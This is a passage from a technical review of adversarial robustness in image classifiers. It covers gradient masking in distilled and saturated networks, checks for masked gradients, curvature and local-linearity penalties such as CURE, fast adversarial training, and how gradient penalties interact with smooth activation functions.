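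Carlini and Wagner's later attacks needed somewhat larger perturbations against distilled networks. The average l2 perturbation was 2.2 with distillation and 1.76 without it on MNIST, and 0.60 and 0.33 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 increase of about 80% is larger than any that Gu and Rigazio reported for the contractive penalty on MNIST, though Carlini and Wagner call the effect of distillation marginal. Rounding may also not be the only reason FGSM fails against distilled networks, because dividing the logits by T did not make it work. Carlini and Wagner could not explain this.

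In a distilled network, the saturation is in the softmax. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, saturated the hidden units as well. They started from the linearity hypothesis and noted that biological neurons can sum only about 10 to 100 inputs linearly, so they wanted artificial networks to be much less linear. They considered Gu and Rigazio's contractive penalty, but thought it would be hard to compute for wide layers and would hurt accuracy. Their penalty instead pushes every unit toward the flat part of its activation function. For a sigmoid unit, the penalty is the slope of the sigmoid, and for a ReLU unit it is the unit's output.

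A saturated convolutional network looked robust on MNIST. Its accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.25 was 98.5%, compared with 83.8% for an adversarially trained network and 5.6% for an undefended one. All three had clean accuracy of 99.3% to 99.4%.

Nayebi and Ganguli also tried multi-step attacks on their saturated networks. Thirty million steps of gradient descent were not enough to reach the wrong label in some cases, such as turning a 3 into a 7. L-BFGS failed in most cases within 1,000 steps. They took these failures as further evidence of robustness. But their attacks had no limit on the size of the perturbation, and a large enough change can fool any useful classifier, so the searches must have been getting stuck.

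In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) trained their own saturated networks to find out why. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM did not change these images.

A sigmoid unit whose weighted sum is 40 has an output of almost exactly 1 and a slope of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The product of three such slopes is about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Dividing the sum by ten lowers the output only to 0.98 but raises the slope to 0.018. Brendel and Bethge therefore computed the gradient on a copy of the network with its weighted sums scaled down, then tested the resulting images on the original. In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, so they scaled down only the last layer.

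| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under FGSM with the rescaled gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98.0% | 2.5% | not tested |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | not tested |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they could not be sure the original networks would fail the same way. But their result removes most of the reason to believe in the defense. It also weakens an argument for the linearity hypothesis. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* observes that the success of such highly nonlinear networks seemed to support the hypothesis, but in Brendel and Bethge's reply, such networks failed against a one-step attack.

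### Flat at the data and steep nearby

A gradient can also be misleading when it is computed exactly. Nayebi and Ganguli moved in a straight line from an image of one digit to an image of another and measured how quickly the network's output probabilities changed. The rate of change varied smoothly in an ordinary network, but in a saturated one the probabilities hardly moved for most of the way and then jumped where the label changed.

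A flat stretch around an image does not by itself make the network robust, because the margin still has to fall somewhere, and that may be close by. Suppose two images are 10 apart and the margin falls from 2 to −2 between them, an average slope of 0.4. If the margin is flat for 90% of the way, the slope over the rest must average 4.

One ReLU unit is enough to hide a nearby boundary. Let the margin at a distance t from a training image be

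m(t) = 2 − 40 · max(0, t − 0.1)

At the image, the margin is 2 and its gradient is zero, so penalties on the loss gradient and on the Jacobian are both zero. But the margin reaches zero at t = 0.15, much closer than the boundary of the linear classifier above, which had a gradient of 4. The penalties also don't help training correct this, because a slight change in the unit's weights leaves the image on the flat part, so the derivative of each penalty with respect to those weights is zero too.

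FGSM fails at this image, but PGD with a random start can succeed. If the budget is 0.2 and the starting point is drawn uniformly from −0.2 to 0.2, a quarter of the starts land above 0.1, where following the gradient crosses the boundary.

In a real ReLU network, a penalty at the training images directly controls only the linear pieces that contain those images. It affects the other pieces indirectly, because they share the same weights. The indirect effect can be enough, as in Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 networks, where the loss became both flatter and much straighter around the images. But the penalty doesn't guarantee this, which is why other methods penalize curvature directly.

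Walker and colleagues examined the extreme case, in which the Jacobian is zero at every training image. Within each linear piece, the logits are Jx + b, where b is a constant offset. If weight decay keeps the length of b below B, the offset can contribute at most √2 · B to the margin, and the Jacobian must supply the rest. For a margin of at least M, the gradients of the correct logit and any other logit must therefore differ by

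‖∇z_y − ∇z_c‖₂ ≥ (M − √2 · B) / ‖x‖₂

For an image of length 10, with M = 2 and B = 0.5, the minimum is 0.13. A network with strong weight decay therefore can't have both large margins and zero Jacobians. The ReLU example avoids this limit by using a large offset, which strong weight decay would prevent.

A test of this on 1,000 MNIST images combined PGD training and mild weight decay with a Jacobian penalty. When the penalty was weak, the Jacobians grew during training. Only strong penalties drove them to zero, and performance then dropped severely. A moderate penalty therefore seems unlikely to make the network perfectly flat at the training images. However, a gradient can be misleading without being exactly zero, and the PGD training would itself have discouraged steep drops near the data.

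### Checks for masked gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes several signs that an attack is failing because of the gradients. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) gives a longer list. Most of the checks rest on the idea that an attacker with more information or more freedom should do at least as well as one with less:

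- **More steps:** An attack with many steps should succeed more often than FGSM, and extra steps should not make it weaker.
- **Larger budgets:** The success rate should rise with ε and reach 100% when there is no limit.
- **Attacks without gradients:** An attacker who sees only the network's outputs should do worse than one who also has its gradients.
- **Transferred examples:** Examples made for a similar network should work less well than examples made for the defended network itself.

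Distilled networks fail the check with transferred examples. Nayebi and Ganguli's networks fail the one with unlimited budgets, as do some of Hoffman and colleagues' ResNet-18 networks. Another warning sign is an unusually large gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and its accuracy under AutoAttack. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that the two accuracies are correlated across networks with useful gradients, and that networks that mask their gradients are outliers.

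*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes defenses that pass the checks for gradient masking but are less robust than measured. If an attack's loss has two terms, such as the logits of two classes, the term with the larger gradient can dominate and pull the attack in a poor direction. The gradients are not blocked, so the usual signs of masking don't appear.

Croce and Hein tested several defenses that act on a network's derivatives. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ordinary adversarial training for comparison:

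| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, as first reported | PGD on cross-entropy | Attack without gradients | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the linearity gap (Qin and colleagues) | 86.3% | 52.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% | 52.8% |
| Curvature penalty | 83.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 38.5% |
| Jacobian trained to resemble natural images | 93.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |

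The penalties on the linearity gap and on curvature held up well. Gradient-based attacks beat the gradient-free one, and AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracies by no more than it did for adversarial training. Gradient-based attacks also beat the gradient-free one on the third method, but that method has almost no robustness. Its gradients were useful to an attacker, and the original evaluation used attacks that were too weak. This method changes what the Jacobian looks like instead of making it small, so its failure is only weak evidence about penalties on the Jacobian's norm.

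Among penalties on the size of the gradient, Finlay and Oberman's has the strongest evidence, because it also held up against an attack that doesn't use gradients. The evidence for penalties on the Jacobian's norm is weaker because they were tested against less thorough attacks.

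## Penalizing curvature and departure from local linearity

Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty made the loss closer to linear as a side effect. Other methods aim directly to reduce the linearity gap γ, the largest error of the gradient's linear prediction within the budget. Two of the best known, CURE and the local linearity regularizer, came from measurements on adversarially trained networks.

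### What adversarial training does to the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) took ResNet-18 networks already trained normally on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, trained them for another 10 or 20 epochs on DeepFool adversarial examples, and compared the loss before and after.

The curvature of the loss at an image is described by its Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. For CIFAR-10, H has 3,072 rows and columns. Its eigenvalues give the rate at which the slope changes along perpendicular directions, and if they are all zero near the image, the loss there is a straight line in every direction. Computing all of H would take too long, but its product with a direction z needs only two gradients:

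Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues deliberately kept the step h well above zero because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear. They have no curvature within a piece, but their slope jumps between pieces, and the step must be long enough to reach another piece to detect a jump.

In the ordinary networks, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. The extra training made the large ones much smaller. It also changed which attacks worked, as these accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 show:

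| Network | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial fine-tuning | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Recomputing the gradient at each step makes an attack much more effective against the original network, but a single step does nearly as much damage to the fine-tuned network as 20 steps do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this somewhat paradoxical, since a simple attack is good enough only against the more robust network.

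To see how curvature affects robustness, they approximated the loss by a quadratic function. Let c be the amount by which the loss can rise before the label changes, and let ν (nu) be the largest eigenvalue of H. The shortest perturbation that changes the label then has a length of at least

(‖∇ℓ‖ / ν) · (√(1 + 2νc / ‖∇ℓ‖²) − 1)

and exactly this length if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. With c = 0.5 and a gradient of length 1, the distances are:

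| Largest curvature ν | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.09 |

When ν is 100, removing the gradient would increase the distance only to 0.10, while removing the curvature would increase it to 0.50. A gradient penalty alone would therefore do little for such a network. In the CIFAR-10 network, the gradient did tend to point in directions of high curvature. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature averaged 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

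### CURE

The natural penalty would be the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions z. But only a few directions have high curvature, and a random z mostly misses them. CURE (short for "curvature regularization") therefore uses one direction that is likely to be among them, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

ℓ(x) + λ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖₂

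The point x + hz lies on the line from the image to its FGSM version. Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at such a point, whereas CURE makes the gradient there match the gradient at the image.

For CIFAR-10, h was 1.5, which changes each of the 3,072 values by 0.027. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that their pixel values run from 0 to 255, but they probably used a scale from 0 to 1, since they wanted to measure the gradient over a neighborhood of realistic size. On a scale from 0 to 1, the step is about 7/255, close to the usual budget, while on a scale from 0 to 255 it would be negligible.

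They applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks that had already had ordinary training. The robust accuracies are for a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-28-10 | Robust, ResNet-18 | Robust, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 94.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CURE | 81.2% | 83.1% | 36.3% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 87.3% | 43.7% | 45.8% |

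Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE as comparable to adversarial training, though its robust accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points lower. On SVHN at 12/255, CURE reached 28.4% and adversarial training 33%. CURE was faster because its penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes around ten at every training step.

The robustness does not seem to come from masked gradients. With 40 or 100 PGD steps, the larger network's accuracy was still 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack was weaker than PGD, reducing accuracy only to 44.5%.

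Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that lower curvature is the main reason adversarial training works. CURE supports this, because it achieves most of the robustness of adversarial training without ever training on the loss at perturbed images. But its penalty does not isolate curvature. Halving all of a network's gradients also halves the differences between them, which CURE penalizes, so it also favors networks with smaller gradients.

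### The local linearity regularizer

Qin and colleagues started from a similar observation. They trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks with different numbers of steps. They then measured γ for perturbations of up to 8/255, using 50 gradient steps to search for the largest gap.

| PGD steps during training | Typical linearity gap γ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
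| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

A loss of 0.69 can be enough to change the label, so if the loss predicted from the gradient is off by 10, an attacker can learn almost nothing from it about the damage a perturbation will do. The networks trained with one or two steps had learned a curved loss surface on which short attacks failed. With four steps, curving the loss no longer defeated the attack, and further steps made almost no difference.

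The local linearity regularizer penalizes γ directly. For each batch of images, training goes through these steps:

1. Choose a random perturbation δ within the budget for each image.
2. Take a few gradient steps that increase |ℓ(x+δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, moving δ back within the budget whenever it leaves. Call the result δ*.
3. Compute the objective ℓ(x) + λ · (the gap at δ*) + μ · |δ*·∇ℓ(x)|.
4. Update the weights to lower this objective.

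The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty on bending, and μ sets the strength of the penalty on steepness.

The search looks for the worst prediction, not the highest loss, but it still detects a loss that rises steeply in a straight line. Suppose the loss at an image is 0.2 and some perturbation raises it to 1.2, exactly as the gradient predicts. The gap for this perturbation is zero, but for the opposite perturbation the gradient predicts a loss of −0.8. Cross-entropy is never negative, so this prediction is wrong by at least 0.8, and the only way to reduce the error below 0.8 without raising the clean loss is to make the loss less steep.

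The same reasoning works for any perturbation within the budget and gives

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ ℓ(x) + γ(ε, x)

Substituting this into the two-term bound shows that the loss under attack is at most 2ℓ(x) + 2γ. With a clean loss of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the loss under attack cannot exceed 0.4, so the attack cannot change the label. A small clean loss and a small gap are enough to protect the label, even without a separate penalty on the gradient.

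Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in another way. They treated the logits as linear near the image, so that all of the curvature comes from the cross-entropy function, which bends wherever it slopes. If p is the probability of the correct class, this gives

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √((2/p) · (γ + e))

where e is the error of the approximation. With p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and no error, the gradient term is at most 0.47. This limit and the simpler one above are both weak when the network is unsure, because p is then small and ℓ(x) is large.

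Penalizing γ alone was nearly as effective as using both terms on CIFAR-10, where dropping the gradient term lowered robust accuracy from 51.1% to 49.4%. The drop was larger on ImageNet, from 47.0% to 41.3%, perhaps because a network's predictions are less confident when there are a thousand classes.

The search also needed fewer steps than an ordinary attack. With two steps and no gradient term, the regularizer gave 44.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with two steps gave 0%. But with one step, the regularizer reached only 1.6%, so a search that is too weak can also miss the curvature.

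### Results against adversarial training

Qin and colleagues compared four methods on CIFAR-10, all using the same WideResNet-28-8 network with softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness. The strongest attack targeted each wrong class in turn, taking 200 steps from each of 20 random starting points. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255.

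| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularizer | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 49.48% |
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |

Adversarial training was the best method under the weaker attack, but it lost 8 percentage points under the strongest one, while the local linearity regularizer lost only 3. This suggests that ordinary adversarial training leaves some curvature that weaker attacks cannot overcome.

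The regularizer's lead over TRADES was small. Its robust accuracy was 52.81% on the larger WideResNet-40-8, while the published TRADES network, which has a different architecture, scored 52.58% under the same attack. Training details mattered about as much as the choice of method. The original CURE network reached 37.57%, nearly 8 points less than the version Qin and colleagues trained. They attribute most gains of this kind to a better learning-rate schedule.

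The regularizer had a larger lead on ImageNet at 4/255. A ResNet-152 trained with it had a clean accuracy of 72.7% and a robust accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 69.2% and 39.7% for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same number of chips, because the search used 2 steps and adversarial training used 30. Qin and colleagues tested 1,000 images, which gives a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference in robust accuracy. They did not run their strongest attack, which would have had to target a thousand classes, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower for both networks.

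The advantage disappeared at a budget of 16/255, where the regularizer had 6.1% robust accuracy and 51.2% clean accuracy, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for adversarial training. Qin and colleagues think this budget is too large for a fair test, since some of the altered images contained faint but visible parts of other objects.

Both penalties remained effective under AutoAttack. Of the 49 published networks that Croce and Hein attacked, the WideResNet-40-8 trained with the local linearity regularizer was the only one whose accuracy did not fall below the reported figure, probably because Qin and colleagues had used an attack that required much more computation than most researchers use. Two CURE networks each fell less than 3 points below their reported accuracy. Croce and Hein did not test the ImageNet network.

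Adversarial training has since reached much higher robust accuracy than these penalties. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, the local linearity regularizer ranks 69th of 99 entries for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and CURE ranks 87th. The top entry has a robust accuracy of 73.71%, but it used a much larger network and 300 million synthetic training images, so its 21-point lead over the local linearity regularizer is weak evidence about which training objective is better.

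### Keeping one-step training honest

Later work mostly uses linearity penalties to support adversarial training, not to replace it. The aim is to train on FGSM examples, which take only one gradient step, while preventing the network from learning a curved loss surface.

In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, a collapse known as catastrophic overfitting. At the same time, the gradients at nearby points stopped pointing in similar directions.

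Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty equal to one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The penalty is 0 if the two gradients point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Unlike CURE, GradAlign ignores the length of the gradients, so it penalizes only changes of direction and leaves the steepness to the FGSM training. It prevented the collapse and brought robustness close to that of training with 10 PGD steps, even at larger budgets. Its entry on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 43.93%, about the same as that of the original PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which is a larger network.

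GradAlign still differentiates gradients, which slows training. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, avoid this by comparing only loss values. They pick two random points within the budget and a third on the line between them, then penalize the difference between the loss at the third point and the value obtained by interpolating linearly between the losses at the other two. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) also penalizes the error of the linear approximation during one-step training.

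This kind of training may not need a locally linear loss. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) found, in experiments on a simple network, that high local linearity seemed sufficient but not necessary to prevent the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) makes the weaker assumption that the loss is convex, meaning that it curves only upward, and finds that this becomes roughly true within a few epochs. A convex loss is highest at a corner of the l-infinity budget, where every pixel changes by the full ε. This fits an earlier experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who restricted PGD training to corner perturbations and got almost the same robustness (50.6% instead of 50.5%).

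*SORA* (2026) uses second-order information in fast adversarial training, and notes that earlier curvature methods such as CURE were not designed for it. According to *SORA*, researchers still lack a precise description of how the loss becomes distorted during the collapse.

Too little curvature inside the network can reduce robustness. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature of the activation function and found that robustness was highest when its largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. With too little curvature, the network could not represent complicated enough functions. The curvature of the activation function is a different quantity from the curvature of the loss around an image.

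### Were the networks too linear?

CURE and the local linearity regularizer straighten the loss around each image, and both made networks harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues had written that adversarial examples are "a result of models being too linear, rather than too nonlinear," and they expected a tension between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use nonlinearity to resist attack. If this were right about the region around each image, the two penalties should have made networks easier to fool.

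A linear classifier can become more robust while remaining exactly as linear, so linearity is the wrong explanation for its vulnerability. In experiments by Galloway and colleagues, a penalty on the absolute weights raised the accuracy of a linear 3-versus-7 classifier under FGSM from 1% to 57%. The vulnerability depends on the size of the classifier's score relative to its weights. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that a small perturbation can change the label if |w·x| is much smaller than ‖w‖. A slope penalty therefore helps when it removes weights that contribute little to the score but that an attacker can exploit.

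A penalty on the linearity gap would also make a linear classifier less steep, because its loss is curved even though its score is linear. In the earlier example of 784 inputs, with a margin of 2 and a budget of 0.1, the worst perturbation raises the loss to 2.06, while the linear estimate from the gradient is 0.59, so the gap is about 1.5. If the weights were a tenth as large and the margin were still 2, the gap would be only 0.009. Slope penalties and linearity penalties therefore have much the same effect on this classifier.

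In the deep networks measured, robustness and local linearity go together. Curvature fell in the networks of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, γ fell by a factor of about 100 in those of Qin and colleagues, and robustly trained networks had fewer linear pieces in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. That paper left open whether fewer pieces make a network robust, result from robustness, or share a common cause with it. CURE and the regularizer help answer this, because they straighten the loss directly and robustness follows. However, both also make the loss less steep, so they do not show that straightening alone would be enough.

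The evidence for more nonlinear models was weaker than it looked because it came from FGSM. FGSM takes a single step along the gradient, which works best when the loss is nearly linear, so it can make networks with a curved loss look more robust than they are. In an extreme case, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network had an accuracy of 86.7% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Goodfellow and colleagues tested their RBF network only with FGSM, and a multi-step attack might have fooled it more often.

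They are still right that many small input changes aligned with the gradient add up to a large change in the loss, and this accounts for much of the vulnerability of ordinary networks. In the fine-tuning experiment, a single FGSM step at 4/255 lowered the original network's accuracy from about 95% to 38%. The attacker needed to exploit the loss's curvature only to fool the network on the remaining images.

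The results also don't contradict their explanation of why examples made for one network often fool another. They suggested that different networks learn similar weights, and all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both misread an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout network and an RBF network. This is evidence that the networks share a linear component, whether or not that component makes them vulnerable.

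Goodfellow and colleagues also saw that a robust classifier must be nonlinear somewhere. A linear model cannot be nearly constant around each training image and still give different answers for different images, but a network with a hidden layer can. A network that does this is flat near the data, and therefore locally linear, but has to bend between the classes. Penalties at and around the training images encourage this shape, provided the bends lie beyond the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed.

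## Why gradient penalties work better with smooth activation functions

Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty gave their ImageNet network little robustness at 8/255, and for years no penalty on gradient size alone came close to adversarial training on that dataset. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, 2024) used such a penalty to come within five percentage points of adversarial training at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget. They attribute the earlier failures mainly to the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero.

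### A penalty on unmodified images only

Their objective for one image is

λ₁ · ℓ(x) + λ₂ · (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

Preprocessing divides each color value by σ = 0.225, so a change of ε in the image changes the network's input by ε/σ. To first order, an FGSM step of size ε therefore raises the loss by (ε/σ) · ‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁. With λ₁ at 0.8 and λ₂ at 1.2, training weighted this estimated rise 1.5 times as heavily as the clean loss. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues left the norm unsquared and used double backpropagation, whereas Finlay and Oberman had squared it and estimated it from two values of the loss.

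Their main network was Swin-B, a transformer, which splits an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them. It uses the smooth GELU instead of the ReLU. They started from a network with ordinary training and continued for 100 epochs, which took about a week on eight GPUs. For comparison, they gave the same starting network adversarial training with three PGD steps per update. The robust accuracies below are under AutoAttack:

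| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, 1/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Robust, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy and took 63% as long, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy grew with the budget, from 0.4 percentage points at 1/255 to 1.2 at 2/255 and 4.5 at 4/255, as one would expect from a method based on a straight-line prediction. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap stayed below 10 points for every budget up to 32/255.

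The near tie at small budgets may make the penalty look better than it is, because the adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that training with smaller perturbations might have widened the gap at those budgets. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training at 2/255 protected better against attacks of that size than training at 8/255 did.

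A stronger penalty did not close the gap. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues raised λ₂ to 1.4, lowered λ₁ to 0.6 and trained the penalized network for another 30 epochs. Robust accuracy rose by 0.9 points to 52.48%, but clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points to 76.20%, so adversarial training was now ahead on both.

How much time the penalty saves also depends on the training method it is compared with. Three-step adversarial training takes eight passes per batch, the penalty five, and training on FGSM examples only four. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin network on FGSM examples with random starting points, it collapsed, and at epoch 57 its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.78% under 100-step PGD. The penalized network never collapsed, and it was 0.8 points ahead under 10-step PGD just before the FGSM-trained network collapsed. Methods such as GradAlign prevent the collapse,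 so they would be a harder test for the penalty than plain FGSM training.

On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, a small residual network had a robust accuracy of 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was much higher with the penalty (77.74% compared with 69.81%). However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline, and the larger network of Mądry and colleagues did better on both measures.

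Masked gradients do not seem to explain the ImageNet result. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points. The penalized network's accuracy was 63.59% on PGD adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained network, and 54% when the same attack targeted the penalized network directly.

### Replacing the ReLU

To test the role of the activation function, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network with ReLUs, and replaced every ReLU with a GELU or a SiLU (another name for Swish). The swap reduced its accuracy to zero, so they retrained it for three epochs, and gave the original ReLU network the same three epochs. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs, with either the gradient penalty or three-step adversarial training. The loss and the penalty had equal weights. These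 are the results at 4/255:

| Activation function | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth activation function raised robust accuracy by 23 to 24 points under the gradient penalty, but only by 1 to 2 points under adversarial training. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) had already reported that smooth activation functions make adversarial training more effective without reducing clean accuracy or adding computation.

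The ReLU network's clean accuracy is the more informative figure because it shows that training broke down. If training had only masked the gradients, the network would still have classified ordinary images well, but it lost most of its ability to classify anything.

The activation function made the difference under this recipe, but ReLU networks can still benefit from a gradient penalty. Finlay and Oberman's penalty gave real robustness to CIFAR-10 networks that used ReLUs, and a weaker penalty might have done less damage to the ReLU ResNet-50. It is also unclear from this experiment which property of the GELU and SiLU matters, since besides being smooth, both let some signal through when a unit's input is slightly negative.

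### What the second derivative does

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the result to how training reduces the penalty. Ordinary and adversarial training use only φ′, the slope of the activation function φ. The input gradient already contains these slopes, so differentiating it with respect to the weights also involves φ″, the rate at which the slope changes. For a ReLU, φ″ is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined and software sets it to zero.

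Consider a unit that computes φ(2x + b) for a single input x. The slope of its output with respect to x is 2φ′(z), where z = 2x + b. Suppose z is 0.1 and a training step lowers b by 0.2, so that z becomes −0.1:

| Activation function | Slope before | Slope after | Actual change | Change predicted from φ″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| GELU | 1.16 | 0.84 | −0.32 | −0.32 |

The step switches the ReLU off and removes its whole contribution to the penalty, but the derivative does not predict this. The opposite step, from −0.1 to 0.1, would add a slope of 2, which the derivative would not predict either. For the GELU, the derivative predicts the change almost exactly.

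*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same limitation for deeper ReLU networks, where the penalty on the gradient of a score has no derivative with respect to the biases (the constants such as b). A penalty on the gradient of the loss can still affect the biases, because that gradient also depends on the class probabilities. But its derivatives don't reflect what would happen if a unit switched on or off. Training can then shrink the weights of active units while other units switch on and raise the penalty again. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce the penalty in a ReLU network. Etmann had also warned that the choice of activation function can strongly affect the optimization of such penalties.

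This account fits the ResNet-50 results, but that experiment changed the whole activation function, not just φ″. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024), in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization*, isolated φ″, but for a different penalty. They penalized the gradient of the loss with respect to the *weights* to improve clean accuracy, and did not test robustness. Without the penalty, ResNet-50 was 76.8% accurate on ImageNet with either ReLUs or GELUs. A moderate penalty improved the GELU network and made the ReLU network worse.

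A further experiment changed only the activation function's second derivative, φ″, that the software used during training. One network kept the ReLU and its slope but replaced the zero second derivative with a smooth bump around the kink, and it did nearly as well as the GELU network. Another kept the GELU and its slope but set the second derivative to zero, and it did about as badly as the ReLU network. Since neither change affects what the network computes for an image, the difference must come from φ″'s effect on the weight updates.

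The same factor φ″ appears when training differentiates an input gradient, so these results make the explanation of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues much more plausible. A direct test would repeat the substitution with the input-gradient penalty and measure robust accuracy.

An activation function can have a second derivative everywhere and still work poorly with a gradient penalty. Dauphin and colleagues also trained networks with zΦ(βz), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This function is the GELU when β is 1. As β grows, it approaches the ReLU and its second derivative becomes a tall spike around zero, so at any moment the second derivative is close to zero for most units and very large for a few. Accuracy with the penalty fell as β rose, eventually below that of the ReLU network, while accuracy without the penalty hardly changed.

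A finite step can avoid the problem. Sharpness-aware minimization, a method closely related to the weight-gradient penalty, moves the weights a short distance and computes an ordinary gradient there. Dauphin and colleagues found that it worked with both ReLUs and GELUs, and suggested that the step in effect averages the second derivative over a distance. Finlay and Oberman's estimate also compares the loss at two points, so it can capture the effect of units that switch on or off between them. This may be why their ReLU networks trained successfully.

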